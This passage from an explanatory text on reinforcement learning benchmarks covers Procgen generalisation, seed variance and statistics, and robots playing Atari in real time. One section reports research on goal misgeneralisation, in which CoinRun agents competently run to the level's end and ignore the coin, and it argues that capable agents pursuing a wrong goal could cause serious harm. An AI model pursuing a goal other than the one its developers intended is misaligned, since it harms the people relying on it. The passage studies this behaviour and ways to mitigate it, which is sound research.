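One game is a narrow basis for general conclusions. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) introduced Procgen, a suite of 16 games with generated levels, including CoinRun, a maze, a space shooter and a game modelled on Frogger. In the standard test, an agent trains on 500 hard levels for 200 million steps, or on 200 easy levels for 25 million, and is then scored on the full range of levels.

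To average across games, Procgen uses a normalised score:

(R − R_min) / (R_max − R_min)

R is the agent's raw score, and R_max is the best possible score or an estimate of it. R_min is the score of an agent trained with the screen blanked out. In CoinRun, R_min is 5 out of 10, so an agent that sees nothing gets the coin in about half the levels.

Agents overfitted strongly in almost all the games and needed up to 10,000 training levels to perform as well on unseen levels as on those they had trained on. The small network that had learned CoinRun almost completely failed to learn across the suite.

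The paper also includes an experiment that imitates how agents train on Atari games. Every episode started at the same level, moved through later levels in a fixed order as the agent succeeded, and ended at the first failure. In most games the agents became competent at the first several levels, so their training scores suggested progress. When the researchers shuffled the order of the levels, they found that the agents had learned almost nothing that applied to levels in general. Agents whose Atari scores rise during training could have the same problem.

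### How far the gap has closed

Much of the later progress on Procgen has come from changes to the network. Jesson and Jiang (2024), in *Improving Generalization on the ProcGen Benchmark with Simple Architectural Changes and Scale*, gave the agent several frames at once, used filters that span time as well as space, and added more filters. These changes cut the optimality gap, the average shortfall from a normalised score of 1, from 0.58 to 0.36.

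Trumpp, Schäfftlein and colleagues (*Impoola*, 2025) averaged each filter's output over the whole image before the final layers, which makes the network less sensitive to where an object appears. Their largest network scored 17% higher on unseen levels than a scaled-up version of the deeper network from the CoinRun study, with 35% fewer weights.

In *Higher Resolution, Better Generalization* (2026), Trumpp, Çağatan and colleagues modified Procgen to draw its games at up to 112 by 112 pixels instead of 64 by 64. They trained agents on 200 easy levels of each of the 16 games, with five runs per game. The best agent scored 0.674 on unseen levels, against 0.527 for the best agent with the older network. Training scores were about 0.9, so the gap between training and unseen levels was still about 0.23, down from about 0.3 at the lowest resolution. Training at the highest resolution took about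 2.7 times as long as at the standard one.

The gap on 200 levels has therefore narrowed but is still large. The benchmark fixes the number of training levels at 200, so it measures how much a method can learn from few levels. Someone who only wants a capable agent can generate more.

In *Stack more levels*, Arimura, Li and Togelius (2026) trained PPO agents on 100 to 50,000 generated Super Mario Bros. levels and tested them on 1,000 others. An agent rewarded only for progress and for winning beat 9.1% of the test levels after training on 100 levels and 64.8% after training on 50,000. One that also earned points for coins and power-ups improved from 20.2% to 85.5%. A third, rewarded for killing enemies, peaked at 82.3% with 10,000 levels and fell to 68.0% with 50,000, possibly because all the agents trained for the same number of steps and so practiced less on each level when there were more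 of them. A level counted as beaten if the agent won any of ten attempts, so these percentages overstate how often an agent would win a single attempt.

### Comparing the gap with random play

A small gap can also mean that the agent is equally bad on both sets of levels. *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?* (Keshari, 2026) recommends measuring how well random play does on the same levels. In Heist, a Procgen game about finding keys and stealing a gem, agents trained for 25 million steps scored 6.94 on their training levels and 3.00 on unseen ones. Random play scored 3.15 on the unseen levels, so the agents had learned nothing measurable that carried over. The gap was 1.54 after 8 million steps and 3.94 after 25 million, mainly because the agents had learned less about their training levels at the earlier point.

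Scores also depend on whether the tester samples actions using the probabilities in PPO's policy or always takes the most likely action. In Miner, a digging game, the same trained agents scored 5.93 on unseen levels with sampling and 0.60 with the most likely action, while random play scored 1.17. Keshari checked the code of 12 earlier Procgen projects and found that nine sampled actions without the evaluation code explicitly specifying it. The Miner agents had trained for only 8 million steps, about a third of the usual amount for easy levels, and the two methods should differ less for agents with more settled policies.

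### Moving the coin

Every ordinary CoinRun level has the coin at the right-hand end. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained PPO agents on 100,000 such levels for 200 million steps, far more levels than the earlier study had needed to close the gap. When tested on levels with the coin in a random place, the agents still avoided obstacles and reached the end, but they generally ignored the coin.

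Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent stays capable in a new situation but acts as though it had a different goal from the one its reward was meant to teach. They distinguish it from a capability failure, in which the agent gets stuck or dies.

The score alone does not show whether an agent is looking for the coin or just moving right. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the experiment, and their trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels. A simple program that kept moving right, sometimes jumping, got it in 55.50%, because the coin is often on the way. The trained agent's small advantage could come from dodging obstacles. In one level it jumped against the right-hand wall indefinitely with the coin visible behind it.

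The agent could have learned to run to the right or to run to the wall, and either would explain this behaviour. To find out which, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable, and the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there. PPO also trains a value estimate, which predicts the return from each screen. This estimate was highest just before the wall, and the presence of a visible coin made no discernible difference to it. The policy and the value estimate therefore relied on different cues, and neither depended much on the coin.

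Similar failures appeared in other games. Agents trained to find cheese in mazes where it was always in the top right corner still went to that corner after the cheese was moved. Other agents, trained to reach a yellow line, then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. They went to the gem 89% of the time, so they had learned to go by colour instead of shape. A person might make the same choice, because nothing in training showed which feature mattered.

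Whether the CoinRun agent has a "goal" at all is less certain. The formal definition compares how likely the agent's behaviour would be if it were pursuing some reward with how likely it would be if it were following a fixed rule. Langosco and colleagues calculated this only for hand-built movements on a small grid, since the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger games. For CoinRun, they inferred a goal from what the agent did when the coin and the wall changed.

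### Why more unseen levels would not have exposed it

Call the reward for getting the coin R, and an imaginary reward for reaching the right-hand end R′. On every level that the ordinary generator makes, the coin is at the end, so R and R′ are equal. Any policy then has the same expected score under both:

E[R] = E[R′], on training levels and on unseen levels

An agent that has learned only to reach the end can therefore have a generalisation gap of zero. Testing it on ten million levels instead of ten thousand would only measure the same average more precisely. In 2018 the deeper network scored 97.8% on unseen levels, which shows that it had not memorised its training levels, but an agent that ignored the coin could have scored just as well.

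Agents need to train on some levels where the two rewards differ, but a few such levels may be enough. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), a separate paper that replicated the result, agents trained with coins spread over the last 20% of the level learned to find coins anywhere. The maze agents needed more variety. They kept heading for the corner until the cheese could appear across quite a large region.

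### What the test assumes about deployment

A good score on unseen levels is better evidence about a trained agent than a standard Gym score, because the agent can't have achieved it by memorising the levels. Testing on unseen levels also compares methods more fairly when every method trains on the same levels. But the score predicts performance in use only if the situations the agent will meet resemble the levels the generator produces, and the designer decides what the generator varies.

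The survey *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) separates tests on new maps, new game modes and new games, because each supports a different claim about what an agent can transfer. It also describes how a test on held-out games can still overlap with training. SIMA, an agent that follows instructions in video games, was tested on games left out of its imitation training, but its image-processing networks had already trained on pictures from some of them.

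The untested changes matter most for safety when the agent remains capable. Langosco and colleagues argue that an agent competently pursuing the wrong goal could do more damage than one that breaks down, because it can use its skills to reach very bad outcomes. An ordinary held-out score would not reveal the wrong goal if it coincides with the right one on every test level.

One response is to change how the training levels are chosen. Suppose the coin is out of place in one level in a thousand. An agent that ignores it loses at most 0.1% of its average score, so ordinary training does little to correct it. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) studies training that looks for levels with high regret, which is the gap between the agent's score and the best possible score on that level. The agent then trains on the rare levels far more often. In grid-world experiments,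 ordinary training on random levels produced goal misgeneralisation, while the regret-based methods were more robust but did not always find the ideal policy. These methods still need a generator that can put the coin somewhere else.

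## Playing Atari games with a robot and a real joystick

In all the cases so far, the game moves forward only when the agent supplies an action through Gym's `step` call, so an agent that needs a minute for each decision gets the same score as one that needs a millisecond. A game on a real screen keeps going while the player decides.

*Physical Atari* (Javed, Modayil and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that plays Atari games without this pause. It moves an ordinary joystick while a camera films the screen. Most of the team works at Keen Technologies, a company founded by the game programmer John Carmack. Carmack is a co-author, as is Richard Sutton, who worked on the 1983 pole-balancing program.

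### A game that keeps running

Researchers call this setting real-time reinforcement learning, as opposed to the turn-based kind in Gym. *Finding the Time to Think* (Muppidi, Darwish and colleagues, 2026) defines it by a small change to the usual loop. The environment advances one frame at fixed intervals and applies whatever action the agent has submitted by then, or a default, typically "do nothing", if there is none. The states, rewards and return stay the same, but the environment keeps advancing while the agent thinks.

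Delay also means that the current state of the game no longer determines what happens next. Suppose two agents face the same Pong position, but one has just sent "up" and the other "down", and neither command has reached the game yet. Their next positions will differ. The usual repair is to count the commands still on their way as part of the state. For a delay of one step, Ramstedt and Pal did this in 2019 by pairing the game's state sₜ with the action aₜ that is about to take effect:

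xₜ = (sₜ, aₜ)

xₜ₊₁ = (sₜ₊₁, âₜ), with sₜ₊₁ drawn from T(sₜ, aₜ, ·)

Here âₜ is the action the agent chooses at step t. The game responds at that step to the earlier choice aₜ, and âₜ takes effect later. With a delay of d steps, the agent needs to know its last d actions.

Agents that search ahead face another trade-off, because a longer search finds a better move but delays it. Muppidi and colleagues trained a small network to decide how long to search at each point. This worked better than any fixed search time in real-time versions of Pac-Man, Tetris and Snake, and in Hex and Go played against a clock.

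Carmack had argued in a 2025 talk that researchers should stop treating Atari like a board game, which waits for each move. According to Keen Technologies' *UpperBound 25 talk notes* (2025), most older algorithms that learn no model of the game cope fairly well with added delay, though scores fall faster in Breakout than in Ms. Pac-Man. Many newer, faster-learning algorithms fail badly because their internal models don't account for a delay between an action and its effect. The notes include no scores, but anyone can check the claim by adding a delay to a Gym task, which takes a few lines of code. If the claim holds, methods could rank differently in real-time play than on the turn-based benchmark.

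### The robot, the screen and the delay

The game runs in the ALE at 60 frames a second on a small computer with a 5-inch screen. Two motors tilt the joystick and a third presses the fire button. The camera sends its pictures to a desktop computer that runs the agent. The team says the system costs under $1,000.

Gym returns the reward as a number, but this agent has to read it from the screen. Square black-and-white markers, similar to QR codes, appear beside the game. One marker indicates a reward of 1, −1 or 0, and another changes whenever a new reward arrives, so that the agent can tell apart two rewards in quick succession. An earlier version of the system read the score digits from the screen, and Carmack wrote in his notes that this was the trickiest part of the project.

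To measure the delay, Javed and colleagues displayed a marker that triggered a particular robot move, and timed how long the joystick's wires took to register it. They averaged 30 trials for each move. Most moves took about 165 milliseconds, and the quickest took 123.

At 60 frames a second, the game advances about ten frames during the 165-millisecond delay (0.165 × 60 = 9.9), while sticky actions delay a move by a third of a frame on average. The 165 milliseconds do not include the time the neural network needs to choose an action. People react about as slowly, so the robot is not at an unusual disadvantage compared with a human player.

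The agent chooses an action every four game frames. By the time one choice reaches the game, the agent has made two more.

### How the agent differs from DQN

Like DQN, the agent estimates action values and uses a replay memory and a target network. The main difference is that its network also receives a running average of the agent's recent actions, in which older actions count for less. This gives it information about commands that have not yet taken effect, which the picture can't show. The network outputs a single value for the picture and the actions together, whereas DQN's network has one output per action.

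The agent also sends each action as soon as it chooses it and updates its network afterward, while the motors are moving. In Gym, an agent can learn before it acts without missing any of the game, because the game is paused.

The learning target also covers more time, with twelve steps of real rewards before the estimate instead of DQN's one:

y = r₁ + γr₂ + … + γ¹¹r₁₂ + γ¹² × (estimated value after step 12)

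A step here is one camera frame, a thirtieth of a second. Twelve steps therefore cover 0.4 seconds, long enough for a command to reach the game and sometimes affect the score. With a one-step target, the only observed reward in the target would result from commands sent earlier.

Javed and colleagues did not test the agent without each of these features, so their results don't show how much each one contributes.

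### Six games and 145 hours

In the first experiment, the agent learned six games from scratch on the robot: Pong, Seaquest, Ms. Pac-Man, Assault, Asterix and Kangaroo. Each run lasted five and a half hours, and the team repeated each game four or five times with the same hyperparameters. The runs took about 145 hours in total, without human intervention. The agent improved on all six games, and its results were similar from run to run.

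One run covers about 1.2 million game frames, three times as many as the Atari 100k benchmark allows but less than 1% of the standard 200 million.

The paper reports average reward per step, not game scores. The rewards are clipped, as in DQN, so outside Pong they don't correspond to game points. The table gives rewards per 1,000 steps, or about 33 seconds of play. These figures come from the graph for the second experiment, which used six hours of training. The last column is the top of each game's scale, which probably marks the trained policy's result on the robot it learned on.

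| Game | Before learning | Top of the scale |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | −12.9 | 5.9 |
| Seaquest | 3.9 | 21.4 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 36.0 | 69.6 |
| Assault | 11.3 | 17.7 |
| Asterix | 6.3 | 23.8 |
| Kangaroo | 0.06 | 3.95 |

On that reading, the Pong agent went from losing a point every two or three seconds to winning somewhat more points than it lost. Converting this into a game score such as 21–15 would require knowing how long the games lasted. In the first experiment, the Pong average over a whole run stayed below zero, but that average includes the early hours, when the agent was losing heavily.

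These results show that an agent can learn from a camera and a joystick within hours despite the delay. The team did not run the same agent in the ordinary emulator, so the results don't show how much the physical set-up reduces performance. The team also tested only one algorithm on the robot, so the experiment can't show that it is better than others.

The 145 hours without intervention are evidence more about the hardware than about the agent. In early versions the motors' plastic gears wore out, and so did the joystick, because the robot moved it too abruptly. The team fitted metal gears, smoothed the movements and added a software rule that stops a motor where it is and cuts its power for a millisecond when it draws more than 1,200 milliamps. The agent's reward does not account for wear, so it gave the agent no incentive to move the joystick gently.

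### The same policy on a second robot

In the second experiment, Javed and colleagues trained agents for six hours, saved the policies and tested them twice without further learning. One test used the robot and joystick from training, and the other used a second robot of the same design with its own joystick.

The policies did worse on the second robot in all six games, and the drop was largest in the games where timing mattered most. In Pong, the paddle moved towards the ball but kept narrowly missing it. The paper shows the second robot's results only in a graph, without exact percentages for the drop.

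The agents improved at Pong and Kangaroo when the team let them keep learning on the second robot, but the team did only two or three runs per game. CartPole learners in the 1980s also failed at first when the pole or track changed, and recovered with more practice.

The two robots differed far less than training and deployment conditions usually do, so the losses suggest that any policy trained on a single machine could fail on another. Javed and colleagues attribute the Pong failure to a tiny mismatch in timing. This is plausible, but they don't report separate delay measurements for the two robots, and a slightly different joystick position could also have contributed. An agent trained on several robots might have learned to tolerate the differences.

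All these results come from one group using one kind of device, and the games are still emulated. Physical variation makes it unlikely that the agent replayed a memorised sequence of moves, but Pong's built-in opponent is unchanged, so the agent could still be using the opponent's paddle to locate the ball.

### Training in simulation, playing on hardware

Many robotics researchers train a policy in simulation and then run it on the robot. Javed and colleagues have not yet tried this with their system, but an undated project page, *Sim2Real Reinforcement Learning for an Arcade-Playing Robot*, describes an attempt at Pong with a general-purpose robot and an arcade stick.

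That robot took about 300 milliseconds to move the stick. Policies trained in simulated Pong with a constant delay scored about 18 there but did not perform well on the real robot. The developer then took about 1,100 measurements of the robot's delay and trained a PPO policy with delays drawn at random from a model of them. The simulation also made the stick pass through its neutral position between "up" and "down", as a real stick must.

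This policy won on the real robot, although it scored only about 14 in simulation, lower than the policy that failed on the robot. Training it took roughly 500 million steps instead of 50 million. The page gives no real-world scores, and the robot won by finding a position from which it hardly had to move, so the win is weak evidence of how well it would play a less predictable opponent.

Drone racing is a more successful example of training in simulation. *MonoRace* (2026) reports that neural-network controllers trained in simulation beat human pilots in a competition. The simulator randomly varied the drone's physical properties during training. Real completion times closely matched the simulated averages, but simulated crash rates predicted real ones less well because the simulator did not accurately reproduce the errors the drone made when estimating its position from camera images.

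A simulator can also mislead researchers about which method is better. *SimRetract* (2026) describes a robot that takes over a retractor, the tool that holds a wound open, from a surgeon's hand. The robot learned from simulated demonstrations, not by trial and error, and grasped the tool in 90% of 50 real trials. Removing the part of the system that marks the instrument in the camera image lowered success from 94% to 88% in simulation, but from 90% to 22% on the real robot. Someone working only in the simulator might have dropped that part as unimportant.

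### A physical version of a Gym task

Lupu, Spieler and colleagues (2026), in *The Open Ant*, built a real version of Ant, Gymnasium's simulated four-legged robot, but had to change the task. The simulated Ant stands about 75 centimetres tall and weighs only 0.9 kilograms, which would be difficult to achieve with ordinary materials, so the real one is a third of the size. The real one receives 24 numbers at each step instead of 105, because many of the simulated Ant's inputs, such as the forces on each part of its body, are hard to measure on a real machine. A `reset` call can't move a real robot back to its starting point, so the robot walks back and forth inside a circle.

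The real Ant learned to walk from scratch in about an hour with two quite different algorithms. People occasionally had to step in, mostly to free the robot from its cables. This is further evidence that learning on hardware is feasible, though two people worked on both this project and *Physical Atari*.

Lupu and colleagues also trained 2,304 policies in a simulation of the real Ant and chose ten whose simulated speeds ranged from 13 to 23 centimetres a second. All ten walked in the right direction on the robot, but the one that was fastest in simulation ranked sixth. Each policy had ten minutes on the robot, so chance may have affected the order.

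*SO-101 Bench* (2026), a set of object-handling tasks for a robot arm, gave a more favourable result on rankings. Every policy succeeded more often in simulation than in reality, by 9 to 31 percentage points, but comparisons between policies in simulation also held in reality. The Ant policies all came from one algorithm with different settings, and small differences between similar policies may be easier to reverse than large ones.

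## The same algorithm with different random seeds: the simulated cheetah and hopper

HalfCheetah and Hopper, like Ant, are simulated robots in Gym that learn to move forward. Both became standard tasks for comparing learning algorithms, and experiments on them in 2017 showed how easily chance can determine the result of such a comparison.

HalfCheetah is a two-dimensional, two-legged runner with six motorised joints. Hopper is a single leg with three motorised joints and a torso on top. At each step the agent sets a torque, or twisting force, for every joint, so an action is a list of numbers instead of a choice between a few buttons. Both robots earn reward for forward speed and lose a little for large torques. Hopper also earns a bonus for every step it stays upright, and its episode ends if it falls. A HalfCheetah episode always lasts 1,000 steps.

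DQN can't control these robots directly, because it needs a separate output for every possible action. Researchers instead use policy-gradient methods such as PPO, TRPO and ACKTR, a relative of TRPO that limits the size of each update with less computation. Another option is DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient), in which one network estimates the value of an action, as in DQN, and another learns to output the action with the highest estimate. DDPG explores by adding random noise to its actions.

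### One method that looked like two

Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, trained TRPO on HalfCheetah ten times with identical hyperparameters, changing only the random seed. They split the runs into two groups of five and averaged the learning curves (score against experience) within each group. The two averaged curves looked like they came from different methods. A t-test, which is commonly used to check whether two averages differ by more than chance, gave t = −9.09 and p = 0.0016.

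Here t is the difference between the averages divided by its estimated uncertainty, and p is the probability of a difference at least this large if the two groups have the same source. Researchers usually call a difference significant when p is below 0.05. These two groups did have the same source, so the result was a false positive. Someone who had labelled one group "new method" and the other "baseline" would have appeared to have a strong result.

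The p-value makes this chance difference look rarer than it was. The same figures appear in an earlier workshop paper by an overlapping team, *Reproducibility of Benchmarked Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks for Continuous Control* (Islam, Gomrokchi and colleagues, 2017), which reports that t and p are averages of tests along the whole training curve. A single test on two groups of five with t = −9.09 would give a p of about 0.00002, so the reported p doesn't correspond to the reported t. The points on a curve also aren't independent. A run that gets ahead early can stay ahead, and testing every point then counts the same chance difference many times.

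A lopsided split is also less unusual than it sounds. Ten runs can be divided into two groups of five in 126 ways, so a random division has a 0.8% chance of putting the five best runs against the five worst. The evidence for a difference was also weaker on Hopper than on HalfCheetah, with the same test giving p = 0.18.

Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, ran a cleaner version with one final score per run. They compared two sets of five HalfCheetah runs as if they came from different algorithms, though both sets used the same DDPG program. Welch's t-test, which allows one method to vary more than the other, gave p = 0.031. With a threshold of 0.05, about one in 20 comparisons between identical methods should come out significant, so this single result is not surprising.

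Colas and colleagues measured how often statistical tests find a difference between two groups of runs of the same algorithm. They repeatedly drew two random groups from 42 runs of one DDPG variant. With five runs per group, Welch's test found a false difference slightly more than 5% of the time. A bootstrap test, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the observed runs, did so about 10% of the time.

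The split experiment shows that the average of five runs can land far from the average of another five. That mattered because most of the papers Henderson and colleagues reviewed used five runs or fewer, and few papers in the field tested for significance. The experiment does not show that the t-test is useless, or that different seeds create what Henderson and colleagues call "statistically different distributions", because all ten runs came from one distribution.

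### Why a seed matters so much

Chance enters a DQN run through the starting weights, exploration, the environment, the draws from the replay memory and the arithmetic on the graphics processor (Nagarajan, Warnell and Stone, 2018, *Deterministic Implementations for Reproducibility in Deep Reinforcement Learning*). A small early difference can grow because an agent produces its own training data. Two agents that differ slightly at the start collect different experience, learn different policies from it, and then collect experience that differs even more.

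Fixing every source of chance makes a run repeatable, but only on the same hardware and software. It doesn't make the method more reliable or show how it would do with another seed. *GzDRL* (2026), which presents software for training agents in the robot simulator Gazebo, reports that five runs of a hovering task with the same seed all scored exactly 18.43. Five runs with different seeds averaged 18.08, with a standard deviation of 1.27.

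### Network sizes, codebases and tasks

Henderson and colleagues also changed one part of the set-up at a time. Each score in the table is an average over five runs of two million steps.

| What changed | Hopper | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, policy network with layers of 64 and 64 units | 2,790 | 2,201 |
| PPO, policy network with layers of 400 and 300 units | 61 | −1,180 |
| TRPO, original code | 2,674 | 1,939 |
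| TRPO, code from rllab, an older research toolkit | 1,303 | 834 |
| TRPO, code from OpenAI Baselines | 2,828 | 205 |

PPO is designed to keep each change to the policy small, but with the larger network its updates changed the policy about 33 times as much as with the smaller one. A lower learning rate might have fixed this, so the score of 61 for this combination of settings doesn't show how large networks perform in general. The original TRPO code did slightly better on Hopper with the large network than with the small one.

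The three versions of TRPO should in principle behave alike, but the one that came last on HalfCheetah came first on Hopper. Some of the gap may not come from the code itself, because the rllab version offered only a linear function for estimating the value of a state, while the others used a neural network. The paper also gives TRPO from OpenAI Baselines a score of 205 on HalfCheetah in one table and 1,255 in another, without explanation and apparently with the same default settings. Depending on which score they used as the baseline, researchers could have made a new method look much better or only a little better.

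The problem extends beyond TRPO. *On The Mistaken Assumption Of Interchangeable Deep Reinforcement Learning Implementations* argues that studies still wrongly treat different implementations of an algorithm as equivalent.

Changing the task can completely reverse the ranking of algorithms. These are the averages for four algorithms on four of Gym's simulated robots. Walker2d has two legs, and Swimmer is a jointed body in a fluid.

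| Task | DDPG | ACKTR | PPO | TRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 5,037 | 3,889 | 3,043 | 1,255 |
| Hopper | 1,632 | 2,547 | 2,716 | 2,965 |
| Walker2d | 1,582 | 2,285 | 2,927 | 3,073 |
| Swimmer | 32 | 50 | 108 | 215 |

The algorithms' ranking on HalfCheetah is the reverse of their ranking on the other three environments. Five runs are too few to establish every step in these rankings. DDPG's lead over ACKTR on HalfCheetah, for example, has a p-value of 0.10. But DDPG clearly beat TRPO on HalfCheetah (p = 0.002) and clearly lost to it on Swimmer (p = 0.004). A paper that showed only HalfCheetah would have made DDPG look like the best method.

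Henderson and colleagues attribute the reversal on Hopper to DDPG's noisy exploration, which can make an unstable robot fall. DDPG then learned only to keep Hopper upright until the time limit, which earns about 1,000 points from the bonus alone. The Swimmer scores are also misleading, because the robot can get about 130 by curling up and flailing without really swimming, and three of the four algorithms averaged less than that. Henderson and colleagues therefore recommend showing the trained policy in action as well as its score.

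### How wide the uncertainty is

A confidence interval gives the range in which the true average of a method plausibly lies. The usual 95% interval is

average ± t × s / √n

where n is the number of runs, s is the standard deviation of their scores, and t is a multiplier that is larger when there are few runs. It is 4.30 for three runs, 2.78 for five and 2.26 for ten. The interval therefore extends 2.5 standard deviations either side of the average with three runs, 1.2 with five, 0.7 with ten and 0.4 with thirty.

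*CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, reports a similar pattern in practice. Averaged over its tasks, the interval was about ±90% of the mean score with two runs, ±40% with three and ±22% with five. With three runs, the competing methods' intervals overlapped for most of training and their ranking stayed unclear.

Many graphs show the standard error, s / √n, instead. With five runs, the 95% interval is 2.8 times as wide as the standard error, so two methods can look well separated when they aren't. Patterson and colleagues advise against reporting the standard error.

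They also distinguish a confidence interval, which describes uncertainty about the average, from a tolerance interval, which describes the range that most individual runs fall into. With more runs, the width of a confidence interval shrinks towards zero, but that of a tolerance interval does not. The tolerance interval matters more to someone who plans to train one agent and use it. In one of their experiments, DQN averaged about −425 on Mountain Car, but individual runs most often scored about −450 and occasionally about −250, so few agents scored close to the average.

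### How many runs a comparison needs

Statistical power is the probability that a test detects a difference that really exists. Colas and colleagues work through a case with two variants of DDPG on HalfCheetah, one adding noise to the robot's actions and the other to the network's weights. Five runs of each gave these results:

- Noise on the actions: average 3,523, standard deviation 1,341
- Noise on the weights: average 4,905, standard deviation 990

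The gap between the averages is 1,382. Its standard error is √(1,341²/5 + 990²/5) = 745, so t = 1,382 / 745 = 1.85, and p is about 0.10. The difference is not significant, but that doesn't mean the variants are equally good. If the true gap is 1,382, the test misses it 51% of the time with five runs per variant and 19% of the time with ten. Colas and colleagues then used ten runs per variant and got averages of 3,690 and 5,323, with p = 0.0037.

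A rough formula gives the number of runs per method:

n ≈ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (σ / Δ)² ≈ 15.7 × (σ / Δ)²

σ is the standard deviation between runs and Δ is the gap to detect. The 1.96 sets the false-alarm rate at 5%, and the 0.84 sets the power at 80%. For the two DDPG variants, σ is about 1,179 and the formula gives 11.4, or 12 runs. Colas and colleagues needed only ten because they tested for a difference in one direction.

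The number of runs needed to detect a gap between two methods is inversely proportional to the square of the gap, so halving the gap quadruples the runs. *What Broke & Why* (2026) applies this calculation to reinforcement learning for language models, where scores varied by about 5 percentage points between seeds. Detecting a gain of 5 points takes 16 runs per method, a gain of 3 takes 44, and a gain of 2 takes 99.

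These figures are only as accurate as the estimate of σ, which usually comes from a few pilot runs. Colas and colleagues give an example in which 17 runs are needed, but underestimating σ by 40%, which can easily happen with five pilot runs, gives a figure of only 7. They recommend at least 20 pilot runs, which is more than many papers use for their final results.

Rare failures are even harder to detect with few runs. Patterson and colleagues found that about 5% of DQN runs on PuddleWorld, a small navigation task, did very badly. Ten runs have a 60% chance of including none of these failures (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60), in which case the average is too high and the spread too small. About 30 runs gave an accurate average. Patterson and colleagues recommend bootstrap intervals by default because they assume little about the distribution of scores. Colas and colleagues prefer Welch's test and would not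 use the bootstrap with fewer than 20 runs. The recommendations conflict mainly when there are few runs.

Comparing several methods raises the risk of false alarms. Four methods make six pairs, and six independent tests at the 5% level would give at least one false alarm about 26% of the time. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, so each pair would need a p-value below about 0.008. Detecting a real difference at that threshold takes more runs.

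Pairing can reduce the number of runs needed. If both methods face the same starting positions and random events, the experimenter can analyse the difference within each pair, and some of the shared luck cancels out. Patterson and colleagues suggest separate seeds for the agent and the environment. With one shared seed, two networks of different sizes draw different amounts of random numbers when they are initialised, so their environments no longer match.

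Running more seeds is an inefficient way to make up for too few test situations. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026) compared two kinds of network in small grid worlds. On a fixed set of test maps, 21 seeds were enough to estimate the gap between the networks to within 5 percentage points. Estimating the gap on new maps in general with the same precision would take 178 seeds, because 64 test maps were too few, so the paper recommended adding maps.

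### Reporting the best run

Some papers report only their best runs. Henderson and colleagues found that the ACKTR paper averaged its top two or three runs and a 2016 paper on parallel training used its top five. Islam and colleagues point out that rllab contained code for searching for the best seed.

The size of the bias is easy to calculate if scores follow a normal distribution. All n runs fall below a value x with probability Φ(x)ⁿ, where Φ(x) is the probability that one run does. The best run therefore averages

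E[best of n] = ∫ x · n φ(x) Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ dx

standard deviations above the mean, where φ is the bell curve. That comes to 0.56 for two runs, 1.16 for five, 1.54 for ten and 2.04 for thirty.

Suppose the weaker variant in the five-run DDPG pilot has a true mean of 3,523 and a standard deviation of 1,341. The best of five runs would average about 5,080, and the best of ten about 5,590. Both are higher than the stronger variant's average of 4,905, so comparing the weaker variant's best run with the stronger variant's average would reverse the result. The bias grows with computing power, because a richer laboratory can take the best of more runs.

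Choosing hyperparameters by their scores has the same effect. If 100 settings are equally good, the one that scores best will look about 2.5 standard errors better than it is. Patterson and colleagues suggest choosing settings with one group of seeds, then reporting only their scores on new seeds. This removes the inflation, but the first stage may still pick a setting that isn't the best, and the final confidence interval doesn't reflect that uncertainty.

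### Tuning the baseline

The 2018 paper that introduced soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm that rewards an agent for keeping its actions varied as well as for doing the task, compared SAC with DDPG on HalfCheetah using five runs. Patterson and colleagues repeated the comparison with 30 runs and the published settings. SAC's average was lower than the 2018 paper reported, and the spread between runs was larger.

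Some examples in the code began training with 10,000 random actions, a step the paper did not mention, and adding this step brought the average close to the published one. Choosing the best 5 of the 30 seeds gave an even closer match, but that doesn't show that the original team selected its seeds. The team's graph shaded the area between the worst and best run, and five runs usually cover a narrower range than thirty. For normally distributed scores, the range averages about 2.3 standard deviations with five runs and 4.1 with thirty.

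DDPG, the baseline, changed more than SAC did. One version of the surrounding code may have treated reaching the time limit as a real ending, a mistake that also affects CartPole agents, and this could have held DDPG back. DDPG improved considerably when Patterson and colleagues corrected the time-limit handling, used settings tuned for HalfCheetah and changed the type of exploration noise. Without the random starting phase, it was competitive with SAC and probably better. The starting phase improved both algorithms.

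A researcher usually spends months on a new method and an afternoon on the baseline. Patterson and colleagues recommend the following:

- Try the same number of hyperparameter settings for every method. If the baseline has one hyperparameter and gets six values, a new method with two should get six combinations.
- Test on a task where the baseline's inventors reported good results, since they probably tuned it well there.
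- Retune the baseline for any new task. In their Lunar Lander example, a simple algorithm easily beat DQN with settings from another task, but DQN improved greatly after tuning.
- When a fair comparison is too expensive, put the new method at a deliberate disadvantage, such as a smaller network. If it still wins, its advantage is probably real.

### Two Hoppers

Even with careful statistics and tuning, a result applies only to the task it was measured on. *Can we hop in general?* (Voelcker, Hussing and Eaton, 2024) compares Gym's Hopper with the version in DeepMind's Control Suite, a similar collection of simulated robots. DeepMind's Hopper has one more joint and a reward between 0 and 1 at every step. Its episodes run for the full 1,000 steps even if the robot falls, with no reward while it is down.

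SAC and two algorithms that learn a model of the environment, ALM and MBPO, were each trained with 30 seeds on Gym's and DeepMind's versions of Hopper. On Gym's, the two model-based algorithms did as well as SAC or better. On DeepMind's, they earned no reward, while SAC learned something but struggled. With 30 seeds per algorithm, chance is unlikely to explain the difference.

Voelcker and colleagues also removed the early ending from Gym's Hopper to see whether it accounted for the difference. MBPO got worse, but SAC and ALM scored about the same as before, so the ending explains only part of it. TD-MPC2, a newer method that also learns a model, does well on DeepMind's version, so the problem isn't common to all such methods.

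Each algorithm trained from scratch on each robot, so the results are evidence about the methods. A paper can show very precisely that MBPO beats SAC on Gym's Hopper, but SAC may still be the better choice for a researcher who wants a hopping robot.

### How many runs papers use

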